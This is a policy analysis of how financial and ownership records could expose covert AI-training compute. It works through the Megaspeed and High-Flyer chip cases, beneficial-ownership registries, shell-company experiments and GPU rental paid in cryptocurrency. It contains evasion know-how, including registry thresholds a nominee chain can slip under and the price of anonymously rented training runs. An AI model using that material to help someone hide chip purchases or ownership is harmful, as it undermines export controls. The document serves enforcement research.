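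The November 2026 rule supplies part of this information. Exporters must file monthly reports on shipments to US-headquartered recipients in the five added countries, as Katten explains, and small shipments are not exempt. But the rule does not cover ordinary sales inside the United States, which is how Hao Global bought its chips. Resale is another gap, because a serial number identifies only the first buyer unless later owners also register. CNAS proposes that companies notify the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, and that chips carry software to verify their location. With both measures, investigators could see chips from 40 separate orders arriving at one site even if the companies that bought them had nothing else in common.

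## Megaspeed and compute bought with lawful money

A company with a plausible use for thousands of chips does not need to split its orders. Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, openly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. US investigators suspect that some of it went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

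### The chips that inspectors didn't count

Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to add up Megaspeed's imports. According to Crypto News Navigator, Bloomberg found that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's counts at Megaspeed's sites reportedly found about 86,000. The imports averaged about $34,000 per GPU, close to the price in the Earthmade indictment, so a filter for false prices would not have flagged them. At that price, the 50,000 GPUs missing from the site counts would be worth $1.7 billion. If they were H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

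The difference does not show that anybody sent chips to China. Some may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not visited. Customs totals can also count a server twice if its owner moves it from one country to the other. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to investigate, writing that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Boxed chips could be waiting for a delayed building to open or for shipment elsewhere.

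According to Thairath Online, Nvidia says it inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times and accounted for all the chips. That is hard to reconcile with a count of 86,000, unless Nvidia meant only the chips it expected to find at those sites. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer, but Bloomberg, which does not, also found no clear evidence of illegal transfers. A short seller published further allegations in May 2026. Short sellers profit when a company's shares fall, so these allegations need independent records to support them.

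### Who owns Megaspeed and who paid

Megaspeed's filings list Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, as its sole owner, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). The filings list the same two officers, both Singapore citizens, for each company. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China.

Journalists and researchers doubt that the filings are complete. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that The New York Times traced it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. The newspaper's reporters found only two employees when they visited the Singapore office, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate beneficial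 owners who "may have ties" to China, which can be true even if Nvidia is right about the shareholders.

Public information does not establish who was running Megaspeed. Press reports say Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023, but US investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she officially left that August. Cotton's October 2025 letter names a different chief executive, who lived in Shanghai. A bank that relied on the two names in the filings could have run its KYC checks on the wrong people.

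Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold, from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going to investing activities in 2024 and $10 million coming from financing in 2023. This may have an innocent explanation, since equipment leased or bought on credit from a supplier is not recorded as a cash purchase under investing activities. Servers held for resale would also be recorded elsewhere, though a company that rents out computing power should not have many of those. In any case, somebody else probably supplied most of the money or credit, and Megaspeed's banks and lenders should know who did.

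### Where the investigations stand

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

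The two departments do not explain what the suspicious activity was, so it is unclear whether a bank's report contributed. They say Commerce sought records from the supplier. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises distributors and resellers to expect similar requests. Nvidia often sells through such intermediaries, so its invoices may not show everything a customer has bought.

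Accounts differ on whether the "no sell" list worked. Cotton wrote that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia when Singapore and Malaysia began to crack down on smuggling that summer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the company kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Listing Megaspeed would achieve little if its subsidiaries could still place orders.

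Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two weeks after press reports about a relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive had made the case notorious (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not claim that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). The companies now need a licence for all goods under US export jurisdiction, and Commerce will normally refuse it. Banks that screen payments against the list can now catch the name "Megaspeed", which was not on the list when the company was buying the $4.6 billion of hardware.

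Singapore is looking into whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, but its prime minister says police investigated Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Malaysian officials are checking whether Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, sent any of its chips abroad. Malaysia's trade ministry never gave the company an export permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, but exports before July 2025 would not have needed one.

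Megaspeed also rented out computing power at many of its Southeast Asian sites to the Chinese company Alibaba, and Nvidia says export rules allowed this. The legal dispute is therefore mainly about whether chips went to China, a question that would matter much less under a ban on unregistered clusters.

### When neither the money nor the purchase looks wrong

Megaspeed points to a more basic problem with financial surveillance. Anti-money-laundering systems look for criminal proceeds and unusual customer behavior. US officials have not publicly alleged that Megaspeed's money came from crime. Its growth was unusual, but many honest cloud companies also grew very fast on borrowed money during the AI boom. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware, about 13 times the $350 million cost of a cluster of 10,000 H100s. If, after two years, investigators cannot establish where that hardware went,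 a careful buyer of the smaller cluster would have reason to feel fairly safe.

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, is an even harder case for the method because nothing about its early purchases was suspicious. By mid-2022, it had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s and spent over 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which draws on the Financial Times. The United States did not restrict the A100 until October 2022. High-Flyer could pay from its own funds and had an obvious use for the chips, since it used machine learning to trade. Such firms often run their own data centres.

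In 2023, High-Flyer's founder set up DeepSeek to pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. An A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation would take about nine days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and three months to reach 10²⁵. A hedge fund's trading cluster was therefore already big enough to break the stricter proposed limits. Such a cluster can switch from predicting share prices to training a language model without any new payment.

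Later purchases by the same company would be hard to pick out too, since an unlawful order from such a customer might look to a bank like another round of investment. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claims that High-Flyer and DeepSeek came to hold about 50,000 newer chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, which US rules barred from China. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s, a version that Nvidia could legally sell there until October 2023. CSIS notes that DeepSeek's technical choices fit the H800 but do not show that it had no H100s.

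The size of the AI industry makes covert purchases even harder to detect. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. A $350 million purchase is 0.05% of that, or roughly what the four companies together spend in four hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the buyer's advantage, because a bank compares a payment with the payer's own history, not with the whole industry's spending. The comparison is fair if the buyer is itself a very large company, or if investigators can see only what chip sellers receive.

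High-Flyer was easier to notice in chip sales records than in bank records. Only four other Chinese companies held as many chips in 2022, all major technology companies, so a list of the country's largest chip owners would have shown a hedge fund among the top five. High-Flyer's bank had no such list, but Nvidia and its distributors could have compiled most of one from their sales.

### Terrorist financing

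Governments have faced this problem before with terrorism. Terrorists often pay for attacks with donations, wages or savings, so the crime comes after the payment. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the best-known example, cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000.

The 9/11 Commission staff's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (2004) examined the hijackers' finances. The hijackers opened American bank accounts in their real names. A helper in the United Arab Emirates sent them about $114,000 in five transfers, the largest about $70,000, and they spent the money on flying lessons, rent and travel. No bank filed a SAR about any of them before the attacks. The staff found nothing in the transactions that should have prompted one, because the banks' controls looked for patterns typical of drug trafficking and fraud, and the hijackers resembled foreign students with money from home.

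The finding suggests that banks can't easily infer a customer's plans from payments. But once the FBI had the hijackers' names, the same records helped it reconstruct their movements and find the people who had sent the money. The Commission recommended using financial information mainly to understand and locate terrorist networks, and was less hopeful about cutting off their funds. Bank records seem to have played a similar role in the chip cases.

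Even a covert cluster of 100 H100s, enough to exceed the strictest proposed limit in 290 days, would cost about seven times as much as the hijackers' entire 2001 plot. The buyer also needs a specialised product made by a small group of manufacturers, whereas almost anyone can sell a flying lesson or a plane ticket. If sellers identify their customers and pass on the names, banks can search for them.

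The comparison also shows how the law can deal with money from lawful sources. A 1999 United Nations convention made it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorism, regardless of how the person acquired them, and FATF added terrorist financing to its standards in October 2001. An AI treaty could define a similar offence of financing prohibited training, though banks would still need some way to recognise it.

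### The promotion offence

US money-laundering law can already apply to lawful money that crosses the border. 18 U.S.C. 1956(a)(2)(A) forbids moving funds into or out of the United States with the intent to promote any of a long list of crimes, including smuggling goods out of the country. Most laundering offences concern the proceeds of crime, but this one does not require them, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *United States v. Piervinanzi* (1994). The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

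Suppose a Shanghai company wires $10 million to a California distributor for servers it intends to smuggle to China. Prosecutors could charge the person who sent the money under this provision even though the company earned the money lawfully. If the company instead paid through an American subsidiary that already held the money in California, the final payment would not cross the border, so the provision would not cover it. Hao Global's payments to Lenovo were domestic in this way, though money had first arrived from abroad.

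Congress would have to add the new crime to the list before prosecutors could use the provision to enforce an AI ban. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the sender intended, which could be difficult in a case like High-Flyer's. A company that buys chips for trading and later decides to use them for prohibited training did not send the money to promote that training. The provision would let prosecutors apply laundering law to clean money, but it does little to help a bank notice the payment.

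### Comparing purchases with the business

When the money is lawful, detection has to rely on signs other than the source of funds. A company that buys GPUs should have somewhere to put them, electricity to run them and some way to earn money from them. Investigators can check whether these match the number of chips it bought.

Revenue is the easiest to check from public filings. Megaspeed reported $294 million in 2024, up from zero. DeepSeek priced its H800s at $2 per GPU-hour when it estimated the cost of training V3, and the same rate gives a rough idea of how many GPUs Megaspeed's revenue could represent:

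- $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $17,500 per GPU per year
- $294 million ÷ $17,500 ≈ 16,800 GPUs rented out all year
- $3 billion of assets ÷ $34,000 ≈ 88,000 GPUs, if all the assets were GPUs

The 88,000 is about five times the 16,800, but that gap is only weak evidence against Megaspeed because the company started 2024 with almost no assets. If the GPUs arrived at a steady pace, it had about 44,000 on average, and a new cloud company could easily have rented out only 38% of them while it was installing machines and finding customers. Accounts for a full year after all the chips had arrived would be a better test. At $2 an hour, 136,000 fully rented GPUs would earn about $2.4 billion a year and 86,000 about $1.5 billion, though lower rents or idle machines could account for part of that difference.

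Electricity capacity is a quicker check. At roughly one kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, Megaspeed would need 136 megawatts for all the GPUs it imported and 86 for those Nvidia reportedly counted. One landlord in Malaysia, Bridge Data Centres, later ended its contract with Megaspeed and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. That capacity could have powered about half the imported GPUs. Megaspeed could plausibly have been running all of them if it had contracts for another 68 megawatts elsewhere, but if it had only 20, investigators should ask where the remaining chips were.

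Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to justify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Meter readings would be better evidence than declared capacity, because a tenant can reserve power that it never uses. Running 50,000 GPUs at full load for a year would take about 438,000 megawatt-hours and cost around $35 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. That is small compared with the $1.7 billion the chips would have cost, but a $35 million shortfall is easy to see in a company's electricity bills.

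The full test needs five sets of records.

| What to establish | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Sales records with serial numbers, customs declarations | Nvidia, server makers, distributors, customs agencies |
| Source of the money | Account history, loan and lease files | The buyer's bank and lenders |
| Chips installed | Serial numbers read from running machines | Data-centre operators, inspectors |
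| Power used | Capacity contracts, meter readings | Landlords, electricity suppliers |
| Income earned | Accounts, customer contracts, incoming payments | The company, its auditor, tax authority and bank |

No single organisation holds all of this information. In Megaspeed's case, the sales records are in the United States, the company accounts in Singapore, and the import and power records in Malaysia and Indonesia. Investigators also need the records quickly. Commerce asked for Nvidia's records at least four months after it opened its investigation, and in four months 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP four times over. Annual accounts take even longer to become available.

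Lenders could supply some of the best evidence because they want to know what secures their loans. Reuters searched a credit registry run by China's central bank and found that companies linked to Huang's family and associates had raised finance against up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*. The filings listed much of the equipment at a data centre in Shanghai. They do not show whether the servers contained restricted chips or when they entered China. The values are for the equipment behind each loan or lease and may not represent new spending, as Outlook India's *Alice Huang Firms Listed $270M AI Servers In China* notes.

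Some loan records identify the specific server used as collateral. The 72-chip Blackwell system in Shanghai was discovered because a company there had pledged it for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) and Bloomberg matched its serial number to a Gigabyte model, according to Gupta's *Nvidia Blackwell servers identified at Shanghai data center*. The borrower has acknowledged providing services to Megaspeed, but Indulgexpress' *Nvidia's Blackwell chips surface in China* stresses that there is no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the system. Banks rarely see serial numbers when they handle wire transfers for servers, but this bank had one on file. Governments could require lenders to record serial numbers whenever they finance AI servers and to check them against a register of chip sales.

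Lenders also have reason to look at who occupies a data centre, since the tenants' rent helps to repay the loan. JPMorgan and Citigroup nonetheless lent $2.8 billion in 2025 to an operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List, and lenders mainly want to know whether a tenant can pay. When they check that, they could also ask about the tenant's GPU purchases and power use.

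A buyer who uses its own savings leaves no loan file, and honest companies will produce mismatches whenever a building opens late or customers are slow to arrive. The test is also better at finding chips that have left a declared site than chips that are misused there. If a cloud company secretly trained its own model on 10,000 H100s, its purchases, floor space and electricity would match. Only its income would look wrong, because those chips would use power without earning the rent they could bring in, about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A hedge fund like High-Flyer would not show even that gap, since it never rented out its chips. Finding prohibited training there would require an inspector who could check what the chips were computing.

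## Ownership registries after the 2022 EU ruling and the 2025 US rollback

An analyst who suspects that forty companies are buying chips for one person needs to find out who owns the companies. Many governments keep registries of beneficial owners that could help. But in November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down the rule that had opened member states' registries to the public, and in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners.

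### What a registry records

FATF's standard on companies, Recommendation 24, requires countries to give their authorities quick access to accurate and current information on who owns a company. Since 2022, FATF has expected a public body to hold that information, unless a country has an alternative system that works equally well. Countries must also prevent the misuse of nominees, who hold shares or directorships on somebody else's behalf. FATF does not require countries to make ownership information public.

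Companies normally file their own ownership information. In Belgium, a company reports each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, address and stake, and uploads evidence such as an extract from the share register, as the law firm ALTIUS explains in *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026). Requiring evidence makes a false filing harder, but the company supplies the evidence too.

German companies currently report anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so four partners with exactly 25% each can all stay off the registry if none has control in some other way. From 10 July 2027, a new EU regulation lowers the threshold to 25% or more, so all four would have to be reported, according to Legal 500's *Changes To The Transparency Register In Germany Effective July 2027* (2026). Five partners with 20% each could still stay off the registry. A company that can find no beneficial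 owner lists its senior managers instead, and from 2027 it will have to explain why.

### A chain that ends at a nominee

Suppose a new German cloud company orders 250 H100s for $8.75 million. An engineer in Munich owns 40% of it, and a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI) owns the other 60%. A law office employee owns 45% of the BVI company, and two investors own 27.5% each. The employee is secretly a nominee for a businessman who supplied the money.

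The German registry lists the engineer. For indirect stakes, current German law generally asks whether somebody controls the company in the middle, and none of the three BVI shareholders has a majority. The 2027 rules multiply the stakes along the chain instead:

- Law-office employee: 45% × 60% = 27%, so the German company must report the stake
- Each investor: 27.5% × 60% = 16.5%, which is below the threshold

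The BVI's own registry has a 10% threshold, so it should already list all three. It is not public, but since April 2026 outsiders who show a legitimate interest have been able to apply for information, according to Mondaq's *Beneficial Ownership Information In The British Virgin Islands, Including Legitimate Interest Access*.

Neither registry lists the businessman. Both countries' laws treat him as the real owner of the 45%, but the registries contain only what the companies filed. To identify him, investigators would have to question the employee, get the BVI company's file from the agent who set it up, or trace the $8.75 million through bank records. The registry still gives them a reason to try, since few law-office employees can afford a 27% share in a company that spends so much on chips.

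Some countries now ask companies to do more to identify who controls them. Since July 2026, Malta has required companies to take "reasonable and proactive steps" to find anyone who controls them by means other than ownership, including through family arrangements, according to Mondaq's *Malta's Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026*. That should improve the filings of careless companies, but a company set up to deceive the registry will not make a serious effort to comply.

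Another limit of ownership registries is that they don't list a company's customers. In the US smuggling prosecutions involving Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade, the hidden parties were customers in China. Prosecutors charged the companies' own owners, whom an accurate registry would have named. A registry would be more useful against a purchase split among several companies.

### The EU judgment

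A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. Luxembourg put its registry online under a 2019 law. A man known as WM, the beneficial owner of a property company, and a company called Sovim each asked the registry's administrator to block public access to their ownership information. When it refused, they went to a Luxembourg court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive was valid, according to the court summary on vLex.

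WM argued that his work took him to unstable countries where publicity about his wealth could get him kidnapped. The Court's reasoning applied to all owners, including those who faced no such danger. It found that public access was a "serious interference" with the rights to private life and data protection, as Tax Journal's *CJEU casts doubt on beneficial ownership registers* reports. Anyone in the world could learn about a person's investments, keep the data and pass them on. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022) accepts that fighting money laundering is a legitimate aim, but finds that public access was neither strictly necessary nor proportionate to it. The EU had previously limited outside access to people with a legitimate interest. The Commission said this term was hard to define, and the Court replied that the difficulty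 did not justify giving everyone access.

The judgment struck down only public access. Companies still had to report their owners, and police, FIUs and banks could still search the registries, so the direct loss to a government investigating a covert cluster was small.

Journalists and researchers lost more, because they often search a registry without knowing which company will matter, and that is difficult if they need permission first. In the chip cases, press investigations uncovered much of the alleged diversion. The privacy argument is still strong, because most people on a registry have done nothing wrong and publication cannot be undone.

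A stated security purpose does not seem to change the outcome. On 3 September 2026, in *Jautiva*, the Court faulted a Latvian law that required publishing the names of all shareholders in public limited companies, including small ones. Latvia's aims included preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case*, the Court did not question those aims but thought less intrusive measures could achieve them. An EU country that published the names of chip buyers' owners to enforce an AI treaty would probably meet the same objection.

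### Access under the 2024 directive

In May 2024 the EU adopted a directive that restores some of the lost access. It divides users into three groups: public authorities; banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties; and people with a legitimate interest. The directive presumes that journalists, civil society groups, academics and people about to do business with a company have such an interest, as Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* explains. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to apply the access rules.

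Ireland's earlier rules required an applicant for registry access to connect the company to someone convicted of money laundering or terrorist financing, or to assets in a high-risk country. A journalist usually needs the registry to find such a connection. Citing Transparency International, Lamb wrote in *UBO registers* in late 2025 that Ireland had not processed a single request since public access ended. Lamb runs a company that sells compliance services, so he has an interest in describing access as difficult, but the earlier rules make his claim easy to believe.

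The new Irish rules drop the connection requirement. Journalists must still apply, but since 10 November 2026 the registrar has had 12 working days to decide. Successful applicants get a certificate that lasts three years and can see up to five years of past filings, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*. Past filings are useful to investigators because a company may change owners soon after it buys the chips.

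Other countries have moved at different speeds. Malta reopened its registry to people with a legitimate interest in 2025 and adopted the more detailed EU rules on the July 2026 deadline. In November 2026, Belgium was still asking members of the public to demonstrate their interest, and Germany's finance ministry had published only a draft of its law implementing the directive. According to Lamb, in late 2025 Poland's registry was still public, France and Spain required a national identity document, which shut out foreign banks, and Luxembourg required proof of a transaction with the company. Lamb also wrote that the European Commission had opened proceedings against eleven member states for failing to report any progress.

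The directive ties a legitimate interest to money laundering, the crimes that generate its proceeds, and terrorist financing. A researcher tracing AI servers would have a much clearer right of access to the registries if an AI treaty added prohibited training to the list of underlying crimes.

### The US Corporate Transparency Act

Before 2021, the United States did not require private companies to disclose their real owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021 as part of a defence bill and over President Trump's veto, required most small and medium-sized companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it, with 23 exemptions. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could search the database but the public could not, according to Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?*.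 The main objection in the Luxembourg case therefore never applied to the US registry.

Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and older companies had a year to file. On 3 December 2024, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide. Appeal judges revived it on 23 December and suspended it again three days later. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025, but a second Texas order remained in force until 18 February. Twelve days later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies.

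FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on 26 March, exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there must still report, but they don't have to identify their American owners. About 32.6 million companies had been subject to the law (West Virginia Attorney General, *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*). The states now suing the Treasury say that fewer than 30,000 remain (Land Line, *BOI reporting*), which is less than 0.1% of the original number.

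The Treasury defended the change by citing its savings, which FinCEN expected to be about $9 billion a year, or roughly $275 for each company originally covered. FinCEN also argued that most small companies are honest, and that banks must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account. West Virginia's attorney general, leading 26 states that opposed the law, added that registering companies was traditionally a matter for the states.

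The average makes the burden on a typical small business look heavier than it was. FinCEN estimated that a company with simple ownership would need 90 minutes for its first report, at a cost of about $82. The more serious weakness in the Treasury's case is that FinCEN never valued the information it would lose. It conceded that it had not done the necessary analysis and that its earlier estimates were partly speculative. The lack of a valuation also weakens the case for the registry, which operated too briefly to produce a record of cases solved.

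Its defenders say police cannot wait for such a record. Two county prosecutors who sued in November 2026 argued that "law enforcement cannot know in advance which companies will warrant scrutiny", according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Their argument applies directly to chip purchases. Bank files could also identify a new company's owner, but they are spread across thousands of institutions. To learn what else that owner controls, an investigator would have to ask each one, but could find out from a single database in one search.

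The exemption also covers the most relevant companies. Hao Global and Earthmade were American companies, and so are most of the distributors that sell AI servers in the United States. A foreign investor who forms a Delaware company to buy GPUs does not have to report its owners to FinCEN.

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already filed. The deletion covers about 15 million records and is due to finish by February 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

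A federal appeals court upheld the law itself in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 5 October 2026. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a court in Oregon to overturn the new rule, according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026). They argue that Congress let the Treasury exempt classes of companies, but not almost every company. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports that they also want the court to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. The court had not decided the case as of late November 2026. A later administration could restore the reporting duty, but it would have to collect any deleted records again, and some of the companies will have dissolved by then.

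### Asking for an anonymous company

A registry depends on somebody checking identities when a company is formed. Often that is an incorporation agent, a firm that sets up companies for clients. In an experiment reported in *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether agents check identities. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 agents in 182 countries, asking for a company that would keep its owner's identity confidential.

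The researchers posed as 21 fictitious customers, as Sharman recounts in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some were ordinary business consultants, while others had profiles that should have worried an agent, such as links to corruption or terrorist financing. The researchers varied the emails at random so that differences in the replies would reflect the wording and not the type of agent who received each email. They then recorded which identity documents each agent requested.

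Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. The shares of all emails sent were lower because many agents never answered, which may have been a way of refusing. If half the emails had gone unanswered, for example, 22% of replies would be 11% of emails, and a customer would still need to contact only about nine agents on average to find one who asked for no documents.

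*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that agents were less likely to reply to a customer who posed a corruption risk, but also less likely to follow the identification rules with that customer. Offering to pay extra also reduced compliance, while mentioning international law had no significant effect.

In a related experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, complied less than firms in developing countries or tax havens, despite their better reputation. Firms in tax havens also became more careful when an email mentioned international law. Decades of foreign pressure on tax havens may explain this. American agents also had less reason to comply, because US law did not then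 require them to identify a company's owners, even though FATF's standard did.

These experiments tested agents, not registries. The first took place in 2011 and 2012, before most registries existed. An agent who agreed by email might also have asked for documents before completing the sale. The results are still a good reason to distrust a registry that relies on agents' checks, because an agent who never asks for a passport cannot notice that the name on a filing is false.

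### Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong and the UAE

The four places in the table appear repeatedly in the chip cases and in official warnings about export evasion. All four require companies to identify their beneficial owners, but none lets the public search that information.

| Place | Who holds the information | Usual threshold | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The company and a central registry | More than 25% | Law enforcement and other public agencies |
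| Malaysia | The company and a central registry | 20% or more | Mainly authorities |
| Hong Kong | The company only | More than 25% | Law-enforcement officers, on request |
| United Arab Emirates | The company and the registrar that licensed it | 25% or more | Authorities |

Hong Kong's system is the weakest for a covert investigation because an officer generally has to ask the company for its list of owners, which warns them. The United Arab Emirates has central records, but the country's many free zones have their own registrars, so an investigator has to know which one to approach.

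Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong sell public records of a company's registered shareholders. Journalists could use these filings to find Megaspeed's parent company, but not to check who ultimately controlled it. In 2025, Singapore began showing in its public records whether a director or shareholder is a nominee. Only the authorities can see the name of the person behind the nominee, but a bank or chip seller that sees the label knows to ask who that person is.

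Foreign investigators usually need help from the local authorities to see the closed records. This may work well between friendly governments, but it is much less dependable if the buyer is a state, or a company that the local government wants to protect.

### Relying on registries for decades

A ban on frontier training might have to last for decades, and the EU and US rollbacks came 28 months apart. If each country had a 3% chance per year of cutting back its registry so far that it no longer helped, one registry would have about a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of staying useful for 30 years. If a chain of ownership passed through three countries, the chance that all three registries would last that long would be about 6% (0.97⁹⁰).

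The 3% is an assumption, and the calculation does not account for a later government restoring what an earlier one removed. It also treats countries as independent, although they influence one another. The BVI, for example, had been under pressure to open its registry to the public, but after the EU judgment it chose to grant access only to those with a legitimate interest.

The EU judgment would barely hinder a treaty inspectorate with the same access as the police, because the registries still hold the data. The US rule would hinder it badly, because investigators may need to know in 2035 who owned a company that bought servers in 2026, and they cannot get that from a registry that never collected the information or has deleted it.

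A regime of this length should therefore use general company registries when they exist, but keep its own record of who owns the buyers of AI chips. This record would avoid most of the objections behind the two rollbacks. It would cover thousands of companies instead of 32 million, and only authorities would need to search it. FinCEN's highest estimate for a first report from a company with complex ownership is about $2,600, which is less than 1% of the price of one H100 server. Sellers could refuse to ship until the buyer had filed. The treaty could also forbid governments from exempting whole classes of buyers, and require more than one country to store copies so that no single government could delete the records.

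A nominee could still sign a false declaration, but inspectors could pose as customers, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman did, to find out which sellers and agents accept declarations without checking them.

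## Renting GPUs with cryptocurrency

A register of chip buyers would not include a developer who rents GPUs. Renting involves no shipment or customs declaration. Some rental marketplaces also accept cryptocurrency, which moves between addresses on a shared public ledger (a blockchain) without passing through a bank. The size of this gap depends mostly on how many suitable GPUs customers can rent without identifying themselves.

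### How the marketplaces work

Vast.ai is an American company whose website lets GPU owners, called hosts, list their machines for rent. Customers buy credit in advance, by card or with cryptocurrency, and use it to rent a machine they choose by model and price. They then start a container (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run) on that machine. Another marketplace, io.net, combines machines from many suppliers into clusters and takes payment in similar ways.

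Akash uses software to do more of the work a company would otherwise do. A customer publishes an order on the blockchain, listing the hardware it wants and the most it will pay. Hosts bid for the job, the customer accepts a bid, and the blockchain records a lease. The customer's deposit goes into an escrow account that pays the host a little at a time until the job ends or the money runs out. The customer sends the container directly to the host.

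An account on such a marketplace generally requires little more than an email address and a means of payment, and using Akash directly requires only a cryptocurrency wallet. A card payment can be traced to a bank that knows who the cardholder is. But Akash's public records, unlike wire transfers, show what hardware was ordered, so an investigator can see how many GPUs an address has leased and for how long, though not who owns the address.

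The marketplaces' supply figures are unreliable because they may include gaming cards, machines already rented, and machines that don't exist. According to press reports, io.net's active GPU connections fell from about 600,000 to 10,000 in April 2024, after a flood of fake entries led it to tighten its checks. Akash's own statistics showed hundreds of GPUs in 2025. None of the three marketplaces publishes an audited count of the data-centre GPUs available to rent. By comparison, the specialised cloud company CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, but it rents most of them under long contracts to large companies it knows well.

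### The price of a rented run

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

- 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds, or about 6.9 million GPU-hours
- 6.9 million × $2 per GPU-hour ≈ $14 million

The $2 rate comes from DeepSeek's cost estimate for its V3 model. Rental prices vary with demand, so the table also shows the cost at twice that rate.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $4 an hour | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
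|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million | 320 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $28 million | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | $278 million | 32,000 |

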